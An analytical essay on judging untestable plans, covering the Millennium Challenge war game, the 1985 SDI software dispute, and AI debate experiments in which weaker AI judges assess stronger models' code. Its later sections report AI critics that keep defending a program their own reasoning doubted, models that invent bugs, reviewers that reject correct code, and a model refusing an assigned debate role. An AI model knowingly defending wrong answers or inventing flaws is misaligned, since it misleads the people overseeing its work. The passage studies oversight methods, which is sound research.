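Like the library's simulation with its random borrowers, the restarted game could test Blue's plan only against the moves that the controllers allowed. Even if the plan had succeeded against all of those, the planners would have learned nothing directly about how it would do against the moves that the controllers had ruled out.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that Blue's landing plan would fail if Red shot at the transport aircraft. The controllers forbid Red to shoot, and the landing succeeds. The landing would have succeeded whether or not the plan had this weakness, so the judge's estimate should stay at 40%.

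Now suppose that Red is allowed to shoot, and that a weak plan would survive one such run in five and a sound plan nine in ten. After a successful landing, the chance that the plan is weak falls from 40% to (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 13%. The run is informative only because a weak plan would probably have failed it.

A plan's success against permitted moves may still be indirect evidence of how the plan would do against forbidden ones, if the same skills would help against both. The run cannot show that they would, so someone has to argue for it separately.

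The same reasoning applies to the services' later claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes an Air Force general as saying that stealth aircraft managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Any such success after 29 July came against defences that Red had been ordered to reveal. Van Riper also dismissed Blue's success at shooting down ballistic missiles. Blue had fired 67 more interceptors of one type than could have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

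The organisers were more cautious about their results than the story of a rigged game suggests. Zenko writes that officials claimed to have validated all eleven major concepts. But in the U.S. Department of Defense's transcript of the September briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan says that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Those two were a permanent core staff for joint operations and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. A scripted enemy matters less for these, since the game could still show whether the staff worked well together. Effects-based operations and operational net assessment, which depend most on understanding the enemy, needed more work.

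### When the simulation itself is in dispute

Kernan also had serious objections to the sinking. The live ships had to keep to peacetime training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual ships to match. The fleet therefore sat within sight of the enemy, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' self-defence systems in the simulation because the systems kept firing at commercial traffic.

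If Red won only for these reasons, its win exposed a flaw in the simulation, not in Blue's plan. A critic of a late-fee program can run the program itself, but Van Riper's attack ran on a model of a fleet. Anyone who repeats the run can still doubt that it reveals a flaw in the plan, because they also need to know whether the model was accurate in the respects that the attack exploited.

Correcting a disputed feature of the simulation can show whether the result depended on it. Van Riper describes one such check. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had worked out the damage from the simulated hits. The organisers then discovered that the simulation had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the most favourable correction possible for Blue, and Blue's losses fell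 by one ship, a cruiser.

The attack therefore did not depend on that fault. But the check left the ships close to the shore, and it did not cover missiles from the ground or from other ships, which working defences might have stopped. A fairer test would have repeated the attack with the fleet over the horizon and its defences working. Kernan mentioned no such test at the briefing, and without one the number of ships sunk is a poor estimate of how many would have been lost in a war.

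Blue's failure to see the attack coming is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on whether a single missile would have hit. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told reporters that operational net assessment was supposed to reveal such things and that "obviously, it failed". The organisers had watched Red prepare and wondered why Blue's staff did not notice, although Cash believed that Bell himself had sensed something. An intelligence summary of 15 July had reported that Red seemed to be practising a simultaneous missile strike on a major American ship. This finding is fairly reliable because both sides accepted it.

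Kernan and Cash never agreed with Van Riper about what sort of enemy Red was. Kernan told Van Riper that he was "playing out of character", and Cash said that chemical weapons made no sense for the persona the organisers had written. Van Riper replied in his report that the persona he used was clearly willing to use them if Blue invaded. This is the same argument as the one about the scheming library borrower, and running the game again would not settle it.

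At the briefing, Kernan gave a different reason for banning chemical weapons. He said that in a war, Blue would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the game's timetable allowed neither. That is a fair reason to ban chemical weapons from a game, but a real enemy might still use them, and the game did not show how Blue would cope.

Controllers who overrule a result can also be wrong about what is realistic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes a war game in which Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway and several of their carriers sank. The umpires cancelled the sinkings, and Japan then lost four carriers in the battle. The example is memorable because the game turned out to be right. Umpires may have cancelled many absurd results that nobody remembers, so the example doesn't show that they should always accept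 a simulation's result.

### What a judge can ask for before the game

Planners can write down what they assume about an opponent before anyone builds a simulation. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they name a "signpost", an observation that would show the assumption failing. They also decide how to try to keep the assumption true and how to cope if it fails.

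With hindsight, we can draw up part of such a list for Blue. We inferred the assumptions in the table from what Blue did and what the organisers said afterwards.

| Assumption | Observation that would break it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| If Red loses its main communications network, it will use phones and satellites that Blue can intercept | Red's units practise with couriers and signal lights | Blue's database described these methods, but Blue kept relying on interception |
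| Red will wait for Blue to attack | Red rehearses a mass strike on ships | Intelligence reported signs of this on 15 July, and Blue did not react to a large air rehearsal on 26 July |
| The fleet can stay at a safe distance | Ships have to use lanes close to the shore | The organisers noticed the problem only when Red attacked |

A judge who knew nothing about naval warfare could have used the second column by asking Blue's staff whether anyone had seen the things it lists. But planners can't list an assumption they have never noticed. Kernan admitted that nobody had thought about where the training lanes would put the virtual ships, so a list written in advance would probably have lacked the third row.

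An independent team that chooses its own moves has a better chance of finding such gaps, because it doesn't need to know what the planners assumed. Cash distinguished an opposing force, which fights Blue during a game, from a red team, which challenges an idea as soon as someone starts writing it down. A red team can do much of its work without a simulation, by describing an attack and asking the planners how they would stop it.

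Giving the red team freedom achieves little if the planners can rule out whatever it finds. In 2002 the same command developed the concepts, ran the game and decided which of Red's moves counted. A judge could ask the organisers to list the forbidden moves before play begins, with a reason for each. The judge would then know which claims the game would not test, and could more easily spot any restriction the organisers added after losing.

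Millennium Challenge provides only weak evidence that red teams improve plans. Bell told Zenko that the game had been a "eureka" moment for him, and estimated that he had since set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. This shows that an experienced commander who had lost to a red team found them valuable, but not whether they improved his later plans. The game did not test assumption-based planning.

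Red's attack also did little good because, Zenko writes, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to accept the bad news from the game. They at least had a test to learn from, whereas critics of American missile defence argued in 1985 that nobody could realistically test such a system before a nuclear war.

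## The 1985 dispute over missile-defence software that could not be tested

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to shoot down Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight. A long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases about ten warheads, possibly mixed with decoys. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to hit them comes as they re-enter the atmosphere, and it may last only 40 seconds. Software would have to detect the launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits. Nobody could stage a rehearsal with hundreds of real Soviet missiles, so the software could not be tested under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack.

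The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, asked a panel of experts to study the computing problem. One of them, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays arguing that nobody could ever trust the software. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop a program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft and did not object to weapons development in general. The remaining members, the Eastport Study Group, concluded that engineers could build the software with technology they could develop within several years. Nobody had written the program, so Congress and the public had to judge between the two views without seeing it run.

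### Parnas's argument

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, did not claim to have found a particular bug. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Software can fail abruptly, because a tiny change in its input can cause a large change in what it does.
2. Large programs become reliable through use and correction.
3. Nobody could use this software under realistic conditions before a war, or correct it during one.
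4. The enemy's weapons and tactics are unknown, and the enemy can choose them to defeat the system.

He concluded that no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system. It might happen to work, but nobody would have good reason to rely on it.

The first premise is partly mathematical and partly an empirical claim about how often large programs contain damaging surprises. Engineers describe most physical structures with continuous functions, so small changes in load cause small changes in behaviour. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will almost certainly hold 15. We can't safely make the same inference about software. The library program worked for every borrower except the one with card number 9999. Computer hardware also has separate rather than continuous states, but it consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software rarely has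 this repetition.

The second premise is entirely empirical. Parnas pointed out that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and that debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests, and bugs still turned up in battle. These examples come from his own experience, but anyone could try to refute his claim that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions by finding one documented exception.

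The third premise is that the war would be over in an hour or so, which would leave no time for debugging. It is also factual, and his opponents largely accepted it.

The fourth combines a fact with a prediction. Designers have to make assumptions about enemy missiles before they can decide how the software will recognise one, how often it will take measurements and how it will filter out noise. In 1985 they did not have the information they needed to make these assumptions. The attacker could also change the missiles on the day of the attack, jam communications or destroy some of the satellites, so designers could not calculate the heaviest load the computers would have to handle. The claim that this would lead to fatal errors was a prediction about both the software and the Soviet Union. As in Millennium Challenge, the plan depended on a model of the adversary, but a real attack could not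 be restarted.

Parnas also argued that better methods would not rescue the project. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its programs using the best academic techniques. The work was supposed to take two to four years but was still unfinished in 1985. The mathematical proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI had no trustworthy specification to prove the software correct against.

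John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in his July 1985 draft *Computing for SDI* that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but Parnas's argument did not need such a law, because even a verified program would depend on its specification's guesses about the enemy.

### The Eastport group's design

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted much of this. The group expected the software to contain errors, ruled out a full-scale test short of war and advised against waiting for a breakthrough in programming. It even thought the designs it had seen from SDI's contractors would probably fail. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as less than 5% of the cost.

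The group chose a design that needed simpler software. Small "battle groups" of satellites would track and attack whatever came within range and send summaries to their commanders. Because no single system would coordinate every shot, some weapons would waste shots on the same missile. In the group's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose their own targets while the missiles' engines were burning needed about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The group thought the extra weapons were worth buying because engineers could test each battle group separately and infer how the whole system would perform.

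The United States already trusted its own nuclear missiles on this basis. It had never launched them all at once, but if a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80% of those missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. This is a strong reply to Parnas, because anyone who believes that the missile force would work has accepted that people can justifiably trust a system without testing it as a whole.

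The system's reliability depends on whether the battle groups would fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and each has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and the chance that fewer than half do is far less than one in a billion. But if they all run the same software, an unexpected kind of decoy might defeat them all, and there could be a 20% chance that none works. Tests of a single group under varied conditions would give a score of 80% in both cases, so a judge could not use them to determine which kind of system the country had.

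The Eastport group recommended varying the suppliers, hardware and software so that one mistake would not appear everywhere. It also wanted research into how often separate teams of programmers make the same errors, because frequent shared errors would undermine this approach. Different suppliers might also rely on the same faulty intelligence about Soviet missiles, just as two teams working from the library's faulty fee rule would both arrive at $2.20.

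Some coordination would still be necessary. While the warheads were coasting through space, the software would have to predict where they were heading and stop too many from converging on one area. The group thought this could substantially reduce the number that got through, but admitted that engineers could check this part of the software only by simulation. It proposed several competing simulators, and red teams to invent attacks.

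### The debate at MIT

In October 1985 the two sides debated in public at MIT. Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that the software was not feasible, and two members of the Eastport group, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, defended its feasibility (Bowyer, 2002). Bowyer recounts in *Video Review* that the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, told the audience that SDI envisaged a "consistent, distributed database". The Eastport group argued in its report, published two months later, that the system could do without global consistency. The audience had therefore first heard the system described as the kind of design that its defenders wanted to avoid.

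Parnas told the audience that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". He took Reagan's goal literally. A country that gives up its nuclear deterrent because it has a missile shield must be extremely confident that the shield will work. The Eastport group aimed lower, at a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed. A system with an even chance of working might achieve that, but it would be a poor reason to give up the deterrent.

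Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the country wanted the software for. Cohen and Seitz later replied to critics in *Star Wars Software* that proposing national policy had not been the group's job. This is a fair description of the group's assignment, but no one can judge whether software is reliable enough without knowing how heavily people will rely on it.

### Comparisons with other large systems

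Parnas had said that large systems had always received extensive realistic testing. SDI officials argued that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman nuclear missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system, without complete testing. Their argument appears in *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. These examples do not refute Parnas's claim, because incomplete testing can still be extensive and realistic.

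Both sides cited the space shuttle as evidence. The Eastport group acknowledged that software errors had delayed launches, but said that none had ever appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. Parnas cited a launch that did not start because events in the computers had occurred in the wrong order, an error that testing had missed. These facts are compatible, and they suggest that careful engineers can protect the most important code while mistakes survive elsewhere. But NASA could postpone a launch to correct the program, and an American commander facing a Soviet attack would not have that time.

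Parnas's essays partly answer the battle-group design, although he wrote them before the Eastport report appeared. He warned that even well-organised software surprises people because its components interact in too many ways to foresee, and that the problem gets worse as the number of independently modified parts grows. Loose coordination would reduce those interactions without removing them. The essays do not discuss the comparison with the American missile force, but the Office of Technology Assessment supplied an answer when it noted that a copy of a faulty program will fail under exactly the same conditions as the original.

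In a letter published in 1987, Parnas also dismissed arguments about how many errors the software would contain, writing that a low error rate would not show that the system was effective. To him, the important questions were whether the software would work acceptably the first time its customers used it and whether anyone could be confident of having found the last serious error. He accepted that useful software contains errors, and asked how anyone would learn which ones were dangerous. *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (Halpern, 2005) therefore does not quite describe his argument when it summarises the critics' case as a demand for unachievable perfection.

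### The verdict of 1988

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether SDI's software requirements were achievable. Its advisory panel included both Parnas and Seitz, and SDI's chief scientist attended as an observer. In May 1988 the agency reported a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it fought a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, and admitted that the threshold was arbitrary. It gave no figure for the probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously. It also thought the system might fail the more realistic tests that engineers could devise in peacetime.

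The agency supported this judgement with the histories of other systems. The long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after years of use and modification. Engineers had tested Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, by firing one or two missiles at it at a time. During tests of the prototype they realised they had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults, and they corrected this within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10% of the operational code. Supporters of SDI could point out that good design had made the mistake easy to fix, while critics could reply that the engineers had needed a test to find it.

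The agency found no existing system similar enough to SDI to serve as a model. It also warned that repeated changes to old software eventually introduce more errors than they remove. The Navy had rewritten one of its combat data systems at least five times since the early 1960s. SDI's software would have to change whenever Soviet missiles did, so good test results might come from a version no longer in use.

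The report also discusses how to measure trust. It uses a definition suggested by Parnas, that software is trustworthy to the extent that people can be confident the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. Suppose a program would fail catastrophically in one of every 1,000 possible battles. The chance that it survives N randomly chosen battles is 0.999^N, which falls to about one in 1,000 after 6,900 battles. A tester who saw that many successes in a row could be fairly sure that the failure rate was lower than one in 1,000.

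Fast simulators could run 6,900 battles. But the calculation works only if the tester draws them from the same range as the real battle, which the Soviet Union would choose. The agency therefore required the tester to understand the expected threat and countermeasures, which brings back the problem in Parnas's fourth premise.

Officials at the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected the agency's conclusions.

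### Why physicists were heard sooner

Scientists had advised American governments on missile defence for decades before Parnas resigned. According to the historian Slayton, in *Arguments that Count*, the leading advisers used physics to assess the performance of radars and missiles but had no way to analyse the risks of computers. Advisers could speak with authority about the danger of a catastrophic software failure only much later, once computing had become an established science. Her article *Disciplining Technopolitics* calls such forecasts "disciplined projections", predictions that get their authority from a discipline's accepted mathematical rules.

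The Eastport report contains a good example of what physics could offer. An orbiting weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers a circle of about 12.6 million square kilometres, or 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If the weapons are spread evenly around the globe and all the missiles are launched from one place, only about one weapon in 40 will be close enough to shoot at them. This arithmetic is easy to check, and buying more weapons does not change the fraction.

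No comparable calculation gives the probability that a program of millions of lines will fail in its first battle. The Eastport group acknowledged that software experts could not support their judgements with "hard figures", and warned that managers might therefore overrule them in favour of designs that appeared to save money on hardware. The group's own estimate that simpler software would require 20% more shots shows how a number can help an argument about software, although the estimate does not measure how reliable the simpler software would be.

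Slayton's account also helps to explain why Parnas's resignation mattered so much. Arguments about computing had carried weight in earlier disputes over missile defence, but officials disregarded them when the subject returned in the 1980s. According to Physics World, the Reagan administration began to take notice of them only after Parnas left the panel. His resignation added no evidence for his arguments, but it showed that an expert with experience of military software believed them strongly enough to act on them.

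### What a non-expert could check

Some of the arguments gave judges something to examine for themselves:

| Argument | What a non-expert could ask for | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Large programs need use and correction | Histories of the telephone network, Safeguard and the shuttle | Whether SDI would resemble them |
| The enemy could surprise the software | A list of what the designers assumed about Soviet missiles | Whether the Soviet Union could defeat those assumptions |
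| Loose coordination would cost about 20% more shots | New runs of the simulation with different attacks | Whether the simulated attacks were realistic |
| Battle groups would fail independently | A list of the code, suppliers and intelligence they shared | How often separate teams make the same mistake |

Other arguments depended on who was making them. "I am not a modest man," Parnas wrote, explaining that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. He also complained that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software and that all its members stood to profit if the programme continued. Someone judging the dispute could check the members' careers and contracts, but people with an interest in a project may still be right about it. In Berkeley, eight computer scientists signed the *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), refusing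 to support the programme. The public could see that respected researchers objected, which is some evidence, but could not test the objection by counting signatures.

The experts' standing was weaker evidence than usual on this question, because nobody had built anything like SDI. Parnas wrote that good design depends on experience with similar systems. The Eastport group wrote that predictions about whether a design is feasible are fairly accurate only when they come from people who have built something quite similar. The United States never built such a system, so neither side's forecast was ever tested. The lack of experience weakened the Eastport group's position more, because the group had to show that engineers could build trustworthy software, while Parnas had to show only that nobody yet had good reason to believe they could.

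## How judges handle criticism of code that they cannot run

Nobody can say which side of the 1985 dispute was right. Researchers who study debate avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers. They hide the answer from the judge, let AI systems argue, and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. In several of these experiments the question is whether a program works, and the judge can read the program but can't run it.

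A judge of code can usually see all of it but has trouble following it, so a critic can only point to something the judge has overlooked. The judges studied by Michael and colleagues, by contrast, could not see the story under discussion, which left hidden passages for a critic to reveal. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when weak AI judges could see all the material, they did not consistently do better after a debate than when they answered on their own.

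### One critic and 976 programs

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then declared whether it agreed that the solution was correct. Both made two rounds of speeches before a weaker model gave the verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

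Nobody had to argue for an answer they believed was wrong, and the critic lost if it attacked a correct solution. This makes consultancy a harder baseline to beat than in experiments where the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. If 74% of the programs are correct, a judge that approves every program is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 42 out of 100. The table shows, with 95% intervals, how much debate changed this score compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

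| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Own check, consultancy | Own check, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
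| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong answers. In the first pairing, the judge wrongly approved 16.0% of all the programs after a consultancy and 8.7% after a debate. It wrongly rejected about 3.5% in both cases. Adding a second consultant did not improve the judge's score, so the extra computing does not explain the gain.

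Part of the 14-point gain in the first pairing came from the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. These seem to have led it to reject good programs when it heard only one side. With simpler instructions, consultancy's score rose from 69 to 77 and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. When the researchers also replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, consultancy reached 82 and debate's advantage fell to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Debate's score stayed between 83 and 85 throughout. The critic therefore mostly made up for the judge's weakness.

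### Checking a claim or accepting testimony

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just reporting them.

Suppose a critic of the library's late-fee program claims that a mistyped century produces a negative fee. A judge can check the claim by putting the year 1926 into the calculation and working out the result. A judge who relies on testimony instead writes that the critic raised a concern about dates and the programmer answered it, then sides with whoever sounded more convincing.

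One debate concerned a program that prints 4 for the input 0 when it should print 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test results in which the program correctly printed 1 and had a special rule for 0, though the program has no such rule. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, although running it once on 0 would have exposed the error.

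The first condition alone can't show that a judge is checking anything. In the three pairings that benefited, the judges scored within three points of their critics, which a judge could do by copying a good critic. So the researchers also had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' replies and record what each judge had done. No person verified its classifications, but modest errors would not explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss, from 82% to 31%.

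Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would benefit from a better critic without checking its claims, or from checking the claims of a critic no better than itself.

### The smallest possible tree

In the researchers' main example of a successful debate, a program must build a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

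The subtree of the top point contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The smallest possible total of the subtree sizes is therefore n + (n − 1), or 2n − 1. The program uses n as the lower limit, so with three points it accepts totals of 3 and 4, although it should reject any total below 5.

When the judge saw only the program, it traced the three sample inputs and a simple case with two points, then approved the program. After the debate, it traced the input n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tried. It found that the program would print "Yes" and a tree whose total was 5, and correctly ruled that the program was wrong.

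In their summary of this debate, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with supplying the bound of 2n − 1. But in the full transcript the critic officially agrees with the program and defends it in both speeches. It worked out the bound only in its reasoning notes, where it also realised that the program might fail but decided to keep defending it because the rules did not let it change sides. The judge may have seen these notes, since the proposer, in its next speech, answers "boundary condition concerns" that the critic never mentions in its own. If not, the judge may have found the flaw without the critic's help. The judge ruled that the critic was wrong too.

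The critic in the main puzzle example also endorsed a wrong answer. It had raised a valid objection but then dropped it, and the judge later checked the objection and confirmed it. A critic can evidently help a judge by naming something to check, even when its own verdict is wrong. Critics would probably help more if the rules let them revise their verdicts.

Many of the judges' mistakes came from checking the wrong thing. In at least 89% of the cases where a judge approved a wrong puzzle answer, it had checked the answer against the proposer's rule without testing the rule itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman made a similar mistake when he called Robodebt's debts accurate given the information available.

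### Why rebuttals made no difference

Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as judges who read the whole debate. In the three pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with either version in 94% to 99% of cases. For the largest pairing on programs, the short version cost about a third as much as the full debate.

One likely reason is that a critic can give a counterexample in a single move. Rebuttals may matter more when the dispute is about how serious a flaw is. If a critic objects to the six copies of the fee rule, the defender can reply that the fee has not changed in fifteen years, which is evidence the judge needs.

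The experiment also measured only the judges' verdicts. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still help train AI systems, but they did not test this.

### An earlier failure and some faulty tests

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate with smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini arguing and GPT-5-nano judging. They used ARC-AGI puzzles and a corrected version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well as judges who also read the arguments.

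The worst results came from debates in which two models each wrote a program. The judge approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after two consultancies and 30% when it read no arguments. When both programs were wrong, it reached the right verdict in 11% of debates and 62% of consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when a judge watches two confident opponents answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right.

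In May, Elasky and colleagues instead attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests and unclear specifications. An audit, mostly by AI reviewers, found problems in 646 of the 1,140 original BigCodeBench tasks. One task was to list the dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs returned ten dates and the judge approved them, but the test required nine. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct verdicts. The two explanations are compatible, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

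The debates helped find this kind of flaw, in which the test oracle is wrong. When two competent models disagree about what a task requires, its specification is often unclear. The audit began with the debate transcripts and flagged nine of the ten publicly reported problems that the researchers used as a check. The audit is less likely to catch a flaw when both debaters read a bad specification the same way.

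### People who could not program

Researchers at New York University tried debate with human judges in 2024. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five judges with no programming experience saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would return. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, and the consultant argued for the wrong output about half the time.

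In the first pilot, the judges were right in 80% of the debates and 100% of the consultancies. In the second, which used harder questions, they were right in 80% of the debates and 90% of the consultancies. With only ten of each, a gap as large as the first pilot's would occur nearly half the time even if the two methods worked equally well.

The researchers do not count these results against debate, because the dishonest consultants were too easy to see through. One question involved a function that counts sentences beginning with the word "I", applied to the text "Hello world". GPT-4 Turbo, assigned to argue that the answer was 1, appealed to metaphor and "abstract" logic. In the second pilot, Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for an answer if the prompt hinted at deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. On harder questions, the models arguing for the correct output made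 many mistakes too. The experiment needed experts who could deceive the judge, and the researchers dropped the project in that form.

One judge checked the code by working through the calculation step by step and chose the answer it gave. Another relied on a consultant's testimony because the consultant gave the same evidence however the judge put the question. The consultant claimed that a list inside the program ended up as 0, 1, infinity and 2, so the output was 2. Tracing the code shows that the output is 2, so the judge's verdict was right, but the third number in the list should be 4 rather than infinity.

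A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), compares people with AI judges on science and technology instead of code. The 507 human participants were not experts on the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

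Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy is still low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a 95% interval of about 47% to 68% for the final accuracy after debate, a range that includes the 50% expected from random guessing.

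Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. These models began far ahead of the people, so they had less room to improve. The contrast in the paper's title may therefore partly reflect how much each kind of judge already knew.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups of similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer. A team that wants several opinions on a disputed patch should probably collect them before its members discuss it.

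### Critics and reviewers who invent problems

McAleese and colleagues (2024) developed CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises AI-written code. They found that AI critics could help people catch bugs but also invented problems. Researchers can use later experiments to estimate how far a judge should trust an AI critic's objection.

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen critic rightly objected to about 19 of every 100 programs and wrongly objected to about 3.5, so 85% of its objections were right. The smaller Qwen critic was right in 67% of its objections to programs. On the puzzles, 92% of one critic's objections were right and 97% of the other's. The researchers think objections to code are less reliable because a critic can easily invent an account of what a program does that seems plausible to a reader who does not run it.

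In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that lowered a counter, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of the correct answer, 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Judges also invent flaws. In another debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing an error that the preceding line of code prevented.

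The critics missed real flaws even more often than they reported nonexistent ones. Of every 100 programs, the larger Qwen critic approved about seven that were wrong, more than a quarter of all the wrong ones.

AI reviewers can reject correct code far more often when they must also explain their rejections and supply repairs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether the code met the requirement. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct solutions in one set of tasks. It rejected 59% when it also had to explain a rejection, and 73% when it had to supply a repair as well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate rose less on the same tasks, from 26% to 36%.

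A strict reviewer catches more bugs, but most of its objections may be wrong. Suppose that 10 programs in 100 are faulty. With the yes-or-no question, GPT-4o would reject nearly all of the faulty programs and about 24 of the 90 correct ones, so about 29% of its rejections would be right. If it also had to explain and repair the code, it would reject all 10 faulty programs and about 66 correct ones, and only 13% of its rejections would be right. Most of the models that Jin and Chen tested are now old, so current reviewers may do better.

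In nearly half of the wrong rejections, the models claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, they described the visible symptom correctly more than 90% of the time, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

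Jin and Chen reduced the number of correct programs that models rejected by running the reviewer's proposed repair. If the original program and the repaired one both passed the tests and gave the same outputs, they treated the repair as unnecessary and overturned the rejection. The average share of correct programs rejected fell from 55% to 16% on one set of tasks and from 69% to 29% on another. This comparison makes the method look better than it might in practice, because it uses the benchmark's own tests, and a real reviewer may not have such good ones.

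Judges using this method would also reject every valid objection about maintainability. If a reviewer rejects the library's program because it contains the fee rule six times and proposes a version that contains it once, both versions will pass the tests and give the same outputs, so the judges would conclude that the reviewer had found nothing wrong. They would be right about whether the program meets today's requirement but wrong about whether people can change it safely.

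AI judges can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, including its position, its length or the fact that they wrote it themselves (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Researchers can detect position bias by swapping the order of two programs and asking again. Length bias is harder to separate from good judgment when judging maintainability, because extra comments may help the next programmer or merely make the code look careful.

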